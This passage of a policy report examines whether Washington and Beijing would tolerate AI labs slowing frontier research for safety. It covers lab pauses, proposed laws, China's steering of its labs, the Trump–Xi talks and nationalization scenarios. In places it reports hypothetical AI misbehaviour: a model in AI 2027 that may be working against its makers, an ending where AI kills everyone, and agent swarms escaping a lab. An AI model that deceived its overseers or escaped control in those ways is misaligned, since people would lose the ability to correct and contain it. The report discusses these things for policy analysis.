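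Anthropic's decision was different because, according to Amodei, no incident or credible fear of one had prompted it. He said the company wanted time to improve its security and the alignment of its models. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects from the teams that build and run its most advanced models. Moving them may slow its capabilities research more than postponing pretraining does, though nobody has published an estimate.

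On the same day, Altman and Brockman published their own essay. They proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and limits on how smart superintelligence may become, with the limits changing over time. They didn't announce another pause. According to Lotz, both companies have acknowledged that slowing down for safety puts a company at a competitive disadvantage.

### Tolerance, or too small to notice

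One way to read these events is that Washington tolerates slowdowns. The other is that the labs slowed down too little to find out.

There is evidence beyond the lack of a reaction that the administration tolerated labs slowing down. Sacks said he would support a lab's decision to do so, and Amodei spent the autumn arguing for slower progress and still signed an agreement beside the president. The administration can also act within days when it objects to a lab's conduct, as it did against Anthropic in February and June. It took no comparable action in the nearly twelve weeks between the September essay and the December meeting.

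The argument that the slowdowns were too small starts with Lifland's estimate, from the AI Futures Project's model, that postponing pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay is so short because the company's staff keep improving their methods with the models they already have, and a run that starts in January can use what they learned in December. Even a week's delay would be only about 8% of the 93-day gap that Raschka measured.

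The 14-day wait matters more if Anthropic keeps it up, because Lifland expects it to delay fully automated research by two weeks, about 15% of the same gap. But Anthropic has only promised to try it, and most of the drawbacks would come later. Officials who saw no harm in the policy in December could change their minds if a much stronger model sat unused for two weeks while a Chinese lab was catching up.

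The government's silence is only weak evidence that it would accept a damaging slowdown, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that before these events, an observer thought Washington equally likely to accept such a slowdown or resist it. A government that would accept one would almost certainly have let a delay of two or three days pass, say with a 95% chance. A government that would resist one would probably have let it pass too, say with an 85% chance, because it had so little reason to act. Seeing no reaction should then raise the observer's estimate that Washington is tolerant from 50% to about 53%. If the delay had used up the whole American lead, a government of the second kind might have stayed silent only 10% of the time, and silence would have raised the estimate to about 90%. The difference between the two results doesn't depend much on the exact numbers.

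The timing also limits what anyone can conclude. It isn't clear how much officials knew about OpenAI's September pause at the time. They almost certainly knew about Anthropic's, which received national coverage such as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), but they had less than a week to respond before the first week of December ended, and government agencies often take longer than that to decide whether they object to something.

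Commercial pressure may also have kept the labs' slowdowns small. A company worried about its competitors will end its slowdown before it loses its position, possibly well before the government starts to worry about China. The lab might then never find out what the government would do. Only a lab with a large lead over its American rivals could slow down long enough to find out without losing its position, and a delay at that lab would also do the most harm to the national lead.

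The evidence supports a narrow version of the first reading. Washington let labs pause for days or weeks while most of their research continued, even though the president disliked the idea of slowing down. It hasn't faced a lab that gave up months of progress, or one that required a person to approve every research step. Two of the responses set out at the start have already appeared, however. Trump urged speed, and his former adviser publicly rejected the antitrust relief that labs may need to slow down together. Amodei's essay was a public appeal, not a formal application, so the Justice Department could still answer differently.

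### What the new Congress may change

Congress had no firm plans when the replies came in September. According to Garekar, leaders agreed that something should be done, and there were loose proposals to address biological and nuclear risks or to ban superintelligent AI. Democrats then won the November midterm elections, and Lotz notes that calls for new restrictions on AI are growing as the balance of power in Washington shifts.

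The strictest bill so far is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since described a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. Depending on how it defines the term, such a ban could require American labs to keep people in charge of research. An official who pressed a lab to drop human approval would then be asking it to break the law.

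Amodei's November essay takes a middle position and outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model's release, training or use inside the lab if the risk to the public is unacceptable. It would have to follow a defined procedure that prevents secret or arbitrary decisions.

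A law like this would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring. It would also go further than a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated privately in Congress. The Next Web reported in October that under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that evaluators wouldn't need a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to do more.

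Lifland supports much of the framework but disagrees about how to slow development. Amodei would block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that labs use for AI research. Amodei's approach requires someone to judge whether a model is safe enough, and Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to keep those judgments from being disputed. An inspector could check a computing cap more easily, though a cap would slow careful and careless labs alike.

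Either law would leave Chinese labs free to continue. Amodei answers that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the country has other ways to hold China back. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security export-control bills for this purpose. If the bills worked, American labs could slow down for longer before losing the lead, so a Congress that wanted both safety and an advantage over China might find it attractive to combine them with one of the laws.

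Trump could veto any of these bills, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. His remarks in September suggest that he would veto a ban or a compulsory slowdown, unless a serious accident changed his mind or supporters attached the measure to a spending or defence bill that he wanted to sign. A new majority has more freedom to act where it doesn't need his signature. Its committees can call officials and lab executives to testify, and demand to know whether anyone in the government has privately pressed a lab to move faster.

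## Whether China would let its own labs slow down

Trump and the USCC both cited China as a reason to move fast, and both treated China's pace as something America couldn't change. The Chinese government can slow its labs more easily than Washington can, and its published plans are mostly about using AI widely rather than reaching superintelligence first. But it has never offered to slow its labs, and some of them want to build the same systems as their American rivals.

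### How Beijing steers labs it doesn't own

Most of China's leading AI labs are private start-ups, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, or part of private technology companies, such as Alibaba's Qwen team. The Cairo Review calls the government's method "state steering" and argues that officials have little need to seize a lab because they can influence it in many other ways.

The most formal of these is registration. Since August 2023, a company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. The search company Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but didn't open it to everyone until the end of August, after regulators had approved it. The rules exempt research that doesn't reach the public, so, like Washington's controls of June 2026, they can delay a finished product for months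 without restricting work on the next one.

Officials have more influence over research through computing power. SASAC, which supervises the central government's companies, has pushed them to invest in computing, support industrial uses of AI and work with open-source developers, according to The Cairo Review. A start-up that trains its models in a state-backed data centre has a clear reason to care about what the state wants. State-owned companies are also large customers, and they can require a model to pass particular tests before they buy it.

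The Communist Party has its own channels of influence over private companies. Companies with enough party members host party organizations, and state funds sometimes buy small stakes that carry unusual rights. In 2021 one such fund bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and got a seat on the subsidiary's board.

Officials can also tell a company privately what they want. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's biggest technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips. The regulator published no order, so the companies had nothing to challenge. A Chinese lab privately told to speed up or slow down could hardly expect a judge to suspend the instruction, as Judge Lin did for Anthropic.

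Beijing's power has practical limits, though. Frontier labs depend on a small number of very good researchers, who may leave if officials run the lab badly. The Cairo Review calls this a "paradox of control", because the government can force companies to cooperate but can't force them to produce the best models. This gives officials a reason not to micromanage the pace of research, whether to speed it up or slow it down. It also means that if a Chinese official ordered a lab to drop human approval, the people who understand the experiments might object or quit, just as they might in an American lab.

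### What the official plans are for

Four documents set out most of what Beijing has publicly said it wants from AI.

The AI Plus policy, which China's cabinet issued in August 2025, aims to spread the use of AI across industry, consumer products, public services, government and science. Its targets are adoption rates above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030 for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications. A lab could contribute a lot to these targets with a cheap, reliable model several months behind the best American one. The part on science is closer to automated research, since it calls for scientists to use AI to speed up discovery. But the American Genesis Mission has the same purpose, and neither programme is mainly about AI that designs better AI.

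The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, combines broad use of AI with control over it. The Cairo Review highlights its provisions on government purchases of computing services, the leasing of computing power, model evaluation, and the management of AI risks from development to retirement. The plan also provides for national monitoring and dispatch of computing power. Officials who could locate chips and direct their use would be well placed to favour a fast lab or withhold computing power from a reckless one. An American president would probably need the Defense Production Act's untested allocation power to do the same.

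The party's October 2025 guidelines for the plan call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and several other technologies. For AI, they call for China to take a leading position in industrial applications. So Chinese planning uses the language of a crash programme for the chips that China can't yet make well, but not for general intelligence.

China presented its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the White House published the American plan. It promotes open-source AI, shared infrastructure, help for poorer countries, common safety standards and a large role for the United Nations. The plan, which doesn't bind any lab, is again mostly about spreading the use of AI, this time abroad, and about giving China a say in the rules.

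The AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version a national standards committee published in September 2025, aims mainly to keep AI under control. It lists loss of control among the risks and makes preventing it one of its principles. This is the document a careful Chinese lab would quote, but it is guidance, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

None of the four sets a date for building artificial general intelligence. That doesn't prove the leadership is uninterested, since a government wouldn't announce a secret programme in a five-year plan. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, said the country should attach importance to developing "general artificial intelligence", though Chinese officials also use that phrase for general-purpose models such as chatbots. But the plans set spending priorities for thousands of local officials and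 state companies, and those priorities have been adoption and chips.

### Signs of a race to automate AI research

The best evidence that Chinese labs want automated research comes from the people who run them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in interviews in 2023 and 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was certain and that it was a step toward superintelligence that could improve itself. Wu's description is much closer to recursive self-improvement than anything in the government's plans. An executive raising money and selling cloud computing has reasons to sound ambitious, but American executives have the same reasons, and officials in Washington take them seriously.

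Chinese researchers also publish work on automating AI research. In July 2025 a group led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University released ASI-Arch, in which AI agents proposed new designs for language models, wrote the code, trained the models and analysed the results. This work covers all four stages of AI research described by Chan and colleagues. The agents ran 1,773 experiments, using about 20,000 hours of chip time, and the group counted 106 of the designs as improvements. But the models were tiny by commercial standards, and many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones. ASI-Arch is good evidence that Chinese scientists know how to automate the research cycle and want to, but it doesn't show how much of the research at DeepSeek or Moonshot is automated. Neither company publishes figures like Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

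Spending suggests the opposite. Early in 2025 Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud computing and AI over three years, while Amazon planned about $100 billion in 2025 alone, most of it for AI. Chinese labs also have roughly a tenth of the computing power sold since 2022, so they would gain less than American labs from agents that can propose experiments faster than the chips can run them.

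China hasn't bought all the chips it could. The United States licenses sales of Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip, but in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent thought the Chinese were trying to build up their own chip industry and were probably many years behind. Two months earlier, Stan (2026) had also found that licensed chips weren't selling, in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

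If Bessent's explanation is right, Beijing has already accepted slower AI research because it values independence from American suppliers more. A government that believed a few months' lead would be decisive would buy every chip on offer and worry about independence later. But the low orders may have other explanations. Chinese companies have been able to rent advanced chips in overseas data centres, which the Commerce Department moved to restrict only in mid-November, and smugglers have supplied others. Low orders for one chip don't prove that Chinese labs lack computing power or don't want it.

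The Cairo Review adds that there is no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in military work, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA. But in June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. Even if that is true, helping an army use existing models is different from running a state project to automate research.

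Chinese labs' progress may depend partly on copying American models. In July 2026 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). He also said that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week that were being used for distillation. If these figures are right, copying has halved the gap, so an American slowdown would slow Chinese labs somewhat too. The 12-to-18-month estimate may be too high, because Anthropic was arguing for tighter export controls at the time and nobody can observe what the lead would be without distillation. Still, the claim that Chinese labs depend heavily on American models seems inconsistent with the claim that they'd carry on at full speed if those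 models stopped improving.

Several Chinese companies appear to be pursuing self-improving AI for commercial reasons, under a government that seems to want them to succeed but has given them other priorities. An American official can reasonably assume that Chinese labs will automate their research as far as their chips allow. There is much less evidence that Beijing has ordered them to do so, or that it would never restrain them.

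### Whether a Chinese lab could announce a slowdown

No Chinese law requires a private company to build better models at a certain speed. A lab that wanted to slow down could also cite a public promise. Zhipu (now called Z.ai), for example, signed voluntary safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves.

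There is no well-known case of a Chinese lab postponing training for safety reasons, though Chinese labs have had delays with other causes. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had put off a new model after failing to train it on Huawei chips. The lull in major Chinese releases in the autumn of 2026 followed the American measures against distillation. An outsider would find it hard to tell a safety delay from a chip shortage, so a lab that wanted to be careful without attracting attention could let people believe it was short of chips.

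A public announcement like Amodei's would be riskier. A Chinese lab founder who warned that AI might escape human control would be repeating a concern from the government's own safety framework, but calling for the whole industry to slow down would mean criticizing a national priority. Chinese business leaders remember what happened to Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, after he criticized financial regulators in October 2020. Within two weeks, the authorities had stopped what would have been the largest share sale in history, by Ma's payments company, Ant Group. Ma had asked for looser rules, so his case doesn't show that officials would punish someone who asked for stricter ones, but it does give founders a reason to find out what officials think before speaking publicly.

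Competition would also discourage a lab from slowing down. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai give away many of their best models, so a developer can switch from one to another in an afternoon. A lab that stopped improving its models for three months might lose users to the others and have to explain the loss to its state-backed investors.

Beijing could coordinate a slowdown much more easily than the labs could themselves. American labs say they can't slow down together without help with antitrust law, which Washington hasn't given them. Chinese regulators could call in the heads of the half dozen companies that matter and tell all of them to keep people in charge of research. They slowed the games industry this way in 2021, when they limited children to three hours of online games a week and then approved no new games for about eight months. Regulators might struggle to check what the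 labs were doing with their AI agents, but no company would need to fear that it was the only one obeying.

Chinese officials might well tolerate a lab that slowed down quietly or stopped after an accident. They would find it harder to accept a slowdown that left China further behind the United States, just as American officials worry about falling behind China. According to the Cairo Review, the most important thing that could lead Beijing to tighten its control over private labs would be evidence that American labs had crossed a dangerous threshold first. Each government is therefore likely to be most patient with a careful lab when the other country seems to be making little progress in AI.

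### How Beijing answered the American proposals

Amodei published the first essay on pacing on a Saturday, and the Chinese foreign ministry responded that Monday, 14 September. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called on all parties to promote "open and inclusive" development. Guo's response was a rebuke, but he didn't refuse to slow down, nor did he say whether Chinese labs were moving too fast or what China would do if American labs paused.

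The Global Times, a nationalist tabloid that belongs to the party's main newspaper, was blunter. In an editorial, it called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes the tabloid's claim that the real aim was to hold back China's AI and keep China out of global governance. The Global Times also argued that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control". Chinese developers cut off from foreign research might indeed repeat others' mistakes, although the newspaper gave no examples.

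The charge of containment has some basis in Amodei's essay. He warned that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the United States and the world. He asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling, distillation and the use of data centres abroad. He also said that a worldwide slowdown would eventually require China's cooperation. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, seized on this combination, saying that Amodei wants China's help with pacing while openly trying to widen the American lead.

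Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American organization, put the difficulty more neutrally in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power, Lee asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei's answer is that the restrictions come first and make cooperation possible, because American labs can slow down only if they are well ahead. That makes sense for an American lab, but a Chinese official would have to accept a permanent disadvantage now in return for a negotiation later.

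Commercial motives were the other theme. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) pointed out that the companies asking for a slowdown were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with China's open-source models. Sacks had made a similar accusation in Washington a day earlier. The accusation is fair, but the warning about swarms of agents could be correct whoever profits from it.

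Some of the criticism would apply whatever the Americans did. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Chinese experts think the labs that want to slow down and the politicians who oppose a slowdown share the goal of containing China. If speeding up and slowing down both count as containment, no American decision about pace could count as a friendly signal.

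This suspicion comes partly from how Chinese analysts see American labs. According to Stan, China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", as though a company's chief executive had been speaking for the government, but Trump had rejected the proposal within two days. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts had already concluded from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic that Washington wouldn't let a lab's values interfere with national security. Someone who believes this will expect an American slowdown to last only as long as the government finds it useful.

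Chinese officials do worry about AI itself. Shortly before Amodei's essay, the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, called for faster work on a system for preventing and managing AI risks. The Chinese word for "safety" also means "security", so such statements can refer to runaway AI, foreign hackers or political dissent, and often refer to all three. An American negotiator couldn't assume that both sides were discussing the same danger.

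### The Trump–Xi talks

The two presidents met three times in 2026 before December, and AI came up each time. They discussed guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan's September article on the state dinner.

When Xi visited Washington in late September, he and Trump agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments published nearly the same wording, which is a modest sign that the agreement is real. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but China's official list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it AI.

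If a swarm of agents escaped from a lab in one country and began attacking computers in the other, a quick message over the channel might keep the victim from treating it as a deliberate attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what a lab does before an incident, including how fast it runs its research.

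American officials soon made clear that they wanted little from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that it couldn't be allowed to "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). About a week after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

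They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition, but BigGo is a news aggregator and a weak source for what was said. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in major military actions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its chip controls again.

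Xi's position may be the most useful result. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi had said much the same in Washington. In the test case, Chinese labs let their AI systems move from one experiment to the next without anyone's approval, which is hard to reconcile with human control. But Xi hasn't applied the principle to research inside labs, and a government can praise human control while its companies give it up. An American diplomat could at least ask whether the principle covers AI systems that build other AI systems, which no one is known to have done.

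The talks therefore only slightly weaken the premise that the rival won't slow down. They show that Beijing is willing to discuss AI risks with Washington and to be seen doing so. But they produced no offer to slow down and no way to verify a slowdown, and neither president is known to have proposed one to the other. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American labs had to keep their technological lead, whatever the two countries had agreed about weapons.

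How much a slight change matters depends on what an official thinks is at stake. An official who accepts Katzke and Futerman's one-in-nine threshold might think a willing negotiating partner is enough reason not to race, but one who expects that America could safely win alone would race anyway.

China also wouldn't have to match American caution exactly to make it practical. In the earlier calculation, a three-month American lead lasted about 19 days against Chinese labs with no human approval. If the Chinese labs kept half as much human approval as the American one, they would move 6.9 times as fast as before and the American lab 5.3 times, so the same lead would last about 56 days. That is still short, but nearly three times as long. A government could seek such partial restraint without a treaty to stop research altogether.

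Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. According to AsiaOne, the issues left for that meeting include cuts in import duties and the future of a tariff truce.

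## Scenarios in which governments take control of AI labs

A government that can't get the pace of research it wants by asking, paying or ordering could take over a lab and run the research itself. No government has done this to a frontier lab, but several writers have described how it might happen. They disagree about whether the state would be more or less careful than the companies.

### From soft to hard nationalization

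In hard nationalization, the state owns a lab or directly commands its work. In soft nationalization, the lab keeps its owners and managers, but the state gains more and more control over who can use its models, when it releases them, and what chips and electricity it gets. A lab could therefore lose the final say over its models without any change in ownership. According to the Cairo Review, the word "nationalization" can hide what matters most, which is who holds the models and has the final say over them.

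The Cairo Review's June 2026 article predicts that Washington will increase its control in three stages before it seriously considers a takeover. The last column of the table compares this forecast with events up to early December.

| Stage | What the government gains | How far Washington has got |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Reports on models, incidents and large computing clusters; security requirements | Far, but mostly through voluntary testing; outside auditors due by 31 December |
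| Conditional permission | A say over which models a lab releases and to whom; access to training runs | Begun in June, with the controls on Anthropic and the delay of GPT-5.6 |
| Operational integration | Classified versions of models, secure facilities, power to direct computing capacity | Partial: OpenAI's deal for classified networks, Anthropic engineers inside the NSA |
| Hard nationalization | Ownership or direct command | Not begun |

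The US government hasn't taken the stages in order. Its intelligence agencies were using Claude two years before it held up the release of a model. One stage doesn't necessarily lead to the next. According to the Cairo Review, the most likely result is something like the defence industry, in which companies stay private but do classified work, need security clearances and serve the government first in a crisis. Seizing a lab would start disputes over compensation, liability and the Constitution that would be hard to settle quickly.

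A lab that wants to keep human approval should worry most about operational integration. Reporting rules and release controls leave the lab in charge of its research, but a government that directs computing capacity can refuse to let chips sit idle while people check results.

### What could bring a takeover closer

The Cairo Review also lists four triggers that could push Washington toward operational integration or a takeover, and five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures.

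| Government | Trigger or condition | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | A model crosses a recognized danger threshold, for example in hacking or autonomous research | Yes, in hacking, with Mythos |
| Washington | Officials learn of a major training run or jump in ability too late, or can't evaluate it themselves | No known case |
| Washington | The armed forces come to depend on frontier models | Partly: the NSA reportedly uses Mythos, but the Pentagon could replace Claude |
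| Washington | A Chinese breakthrough, a large offshore computing loophole, or threatening military use of AI by a rival | Partly: Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models, and Chinese companies rented chips abroad |
| Beijing | A lab becomes indispensable and resists state guidance | No known case |
| Beijing | A Chinese model causes a major safety or political incident | No known case |
| Beijing | War, a crisis over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten access to computing power | Partly: the United States tightened its chip controls in November |
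| Beijing | American labs cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on private companies whose incentives differ from the state's | Partly: Mythos crossed one, but no Chinese lab has openly defied the state |
| Beijing | Labs use foreign computing or capital in ways Beijing finds unacceptable | Partly: they have rented chips abroad, without a known objection from Beijing |

None of these nine is a lab working too slowly. A slowdown could still contribute to a takeover if it let a Chinese lab pull ahead, but officials would then be reacting to the Chinese breakthrough. Without such a breakthrough, Washington would have little reason to seize a lab for being slow.

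The list is more useful for predicting the direction of policy than for predicting a takeover. Mythos met the clearest American trigger in April, and the government responded by controlling releases. Beijing would probably also start with milder measures than expropriation, such as tighter licensing, compulsory access to models or direct instructions to managers.

The US and Chinese governments could also prompt each other to take control of their labs. According to the Cairo Review, the biggest danger is that each side mistakes the other's soft nationalization for a military programme. If Washington took over American labs, Beijing might conclude that the Americans had found something dangerous and take over its own.

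### Equity stakes and a phrase in a draft bill

The American proposal that looks most like nationalization is for the government to own part of the labs. On 5 June 2026, the day he signed the memorandum on faster military use of AI, Trump told reporters that giving the public a "partnership" in the AI revolution "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Senator Bernie Sanders had also expressed interest in public stakes (PYMNTS, 2026, *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes*).

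Senior officials have discussed buying stakes in AI labs, and Sam Altman has suggested OpenAI might hand over shares voluntarily, according to reports relayed in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. By July, Altman was suggesting that American sovereign funds receive a 5% stake in each leading AI company, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). When TIME asked Trump in the autumn about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (interview covered by Stan). His administration set a precedent by taking a stake in the chipmaker Intel, which it still holds.

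The rights attached to a government's shares in a lab matter more than the size of its stake. A 5% shareholder normally can't tell a company how fast to do research, but an American stake could come with a board seat or a veto. The Chinese state fund that bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary got a board seat as part of the deal. The government's financial interest is a weaker reason to expect pressure for speed. If a three-month delay reduced a lab's value by $10 billion, a 5% owner would lose $500 million on paper, which is very little for the federal government.

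Takeovers have also started to come up in Congress, where a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review describes the phrase as early contingency planning, which seems right. The phrase gives no one the power to seize anything, but it shows that the idea of a takeover is now acceptable enough to include in a draft bill.

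### How a state project might begin

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. The chapter *IV. The Project* presents this mainly as a forecast. He compares it to the spring of 2020, when American leaders ignored the coronavirus for weeks and then, within a few more, shut down the country and spent more than a tenth of national income. He expects officials to change course similarly on AI once they see a frightening demonstration or discover how many Chinese spies are in the labs.

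The labs would then merge, more or less "voluntarily", into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. Aschenbrenner compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for an enormous data centre.

Mythos was arguably the kind of demonstration Aschenbrenner had in mind, but it changed much less than he expected. The US government responded with tests, release controls and later a voluntary accord. The president called the labs' warnings a hoax. Aschenbrenner's forecast still has two years to come true, but officials have so far got most of what they wanted without merging any labs.

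*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that governments usually leave militarily important technologies in private hands. Armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computing, yet private companies developed and still supply most of these, and the state is often not their largest customer. Nationalizing an industry is expensive, and a government can usually keep its secrets and its technological lead without doing so. Aschenbrenner instead compares AI to nuclear weapons, for which private companies make parts but may never possess a finished weapon. Which comparison fits better depends on whether a lead of a few months in AI can be decisive. If it can't, the state has little reason to take over the labs when it can buy their technology.

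*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has the government take control in small steps. A staffer drafts a memo of options for the president, from business as usual to full nationalization of the leading lab, OpenBrain. Advisers from the tech industry warn that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and the president only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's military contract. China then steals OpenBrain's best model, and the White House puts soldiers and intelligence officers on the company's security team. The White House also plans how it could use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from weaker American labs and give them to OpenBrain.

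The government takes control of safety last, in October 2027. An employee leaks a memo warning that the newest model may be working against its makers, and the public is furious. In response, the government forms an Oversight Committee of officials and company executives.

Barnett and Scher's research agenda describes a "US National Project" that could begin by absorbing all the American labs, backing one of them, or forming a partnership with industry. The project would seek a military advantage large enough for the United States to stop other countries from building dangerous AI. Barnett and Scher chose the scenario because they think the government may well attempt it, but they consider it too dangerous to recommend.

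### Who would decide to slow down

| Scenario | Who runs the project | Who decides whether to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Labs, cloud companies and government in a joint venture | A government chain of command, not worked out |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | One company that absorbs its rivals, overseen by the president | A committee of executives and officials, by vote |
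| Barnett and Scher's national project | The government, directly or through a chosen developer | Left as a research question |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's centralized project | The government | A civilian board of experts whose decisions bind the project |

Aschenbrenner imagines an AI project whose safety tests look ambiguous and whose leaders are wondering whether to delay the next training run by three months. Then they hear that China has stolen their model and is racing ahead. He doesn't settle whether they should delay, but he wants an elected government, with courts and checks and balances, to make that choice because he doesn't trust any CEO with such power. He isn't confident that the government would be competent, though, and writes that almost nobody has worked out how the checks should function.

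In *AI 2027*, the committee makes a similar choice when OpenBrain is only two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down the suspect model and builds one whose reasoning people can read. The new model speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for the old one, and by December the American lead is gone.

To regain the lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, against DeepCent's 10%, and it slowly pulls ahead. This works legally only because the trailing companies' leaders, in return for a place in the project, agree not to sue and to accept token payments.

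If two of the six had voted the other way, the story would have had the other ending, in which the AI kills everyone. The slowdown ending has a drawback too. *AI 2027*'s summary describes a superintelligence that obeys senior company and government officials, "giving them power over the fate of humanity". The writers chose all these numbers, so the story doesn't prove that a slowdown can be made up for in this way. They also say the slowdown ending isn't what they recommend.

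Their later advice is different. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project now wants to delay superintelligence to 2040, with more openness from the labs and power spread across more companies and countries. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers, discussed the plan on a Lawfare podcast. Under the plan, the United States and China would share a great deal about their AI research so that neither feels it has to race.

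#### A board that can say no

The most detailed answer comes from Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea. It recommends seven features:

1. Rules for reporting dangerous capabilities quickly, with protection for staff who object.
2. Thresholds at which development must stop, and procedures for stopping it.
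3. A board with binding authority.
4. An internal audit team, and a separate team that estimates the risk.
5. An office that tracks rival countries and plans for crises.
6. A programme to develop ways of verifying international agreements.
7. A plan for automated research, with limits on how much authority AI systems get.

The board would consist of civilians who understand AI risk and would get its powers from an act of Congress. The technical staff would have to argue from evidence that a step was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree, before the project could start a major training run, use a new model internally, or give that model more permissions. Any technical employee could halt a training run at once, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. The president could also halt a run, but only the board could let it resume.

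Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a hard limit on how much AI systems may speed up the research. If they make it 30 times faster, people may need 30 times as many hours to review it, so a project with 20 reviewers would need 600. This is close to the human oversight in the test case, although the board would approve large steps rather than every experiment.

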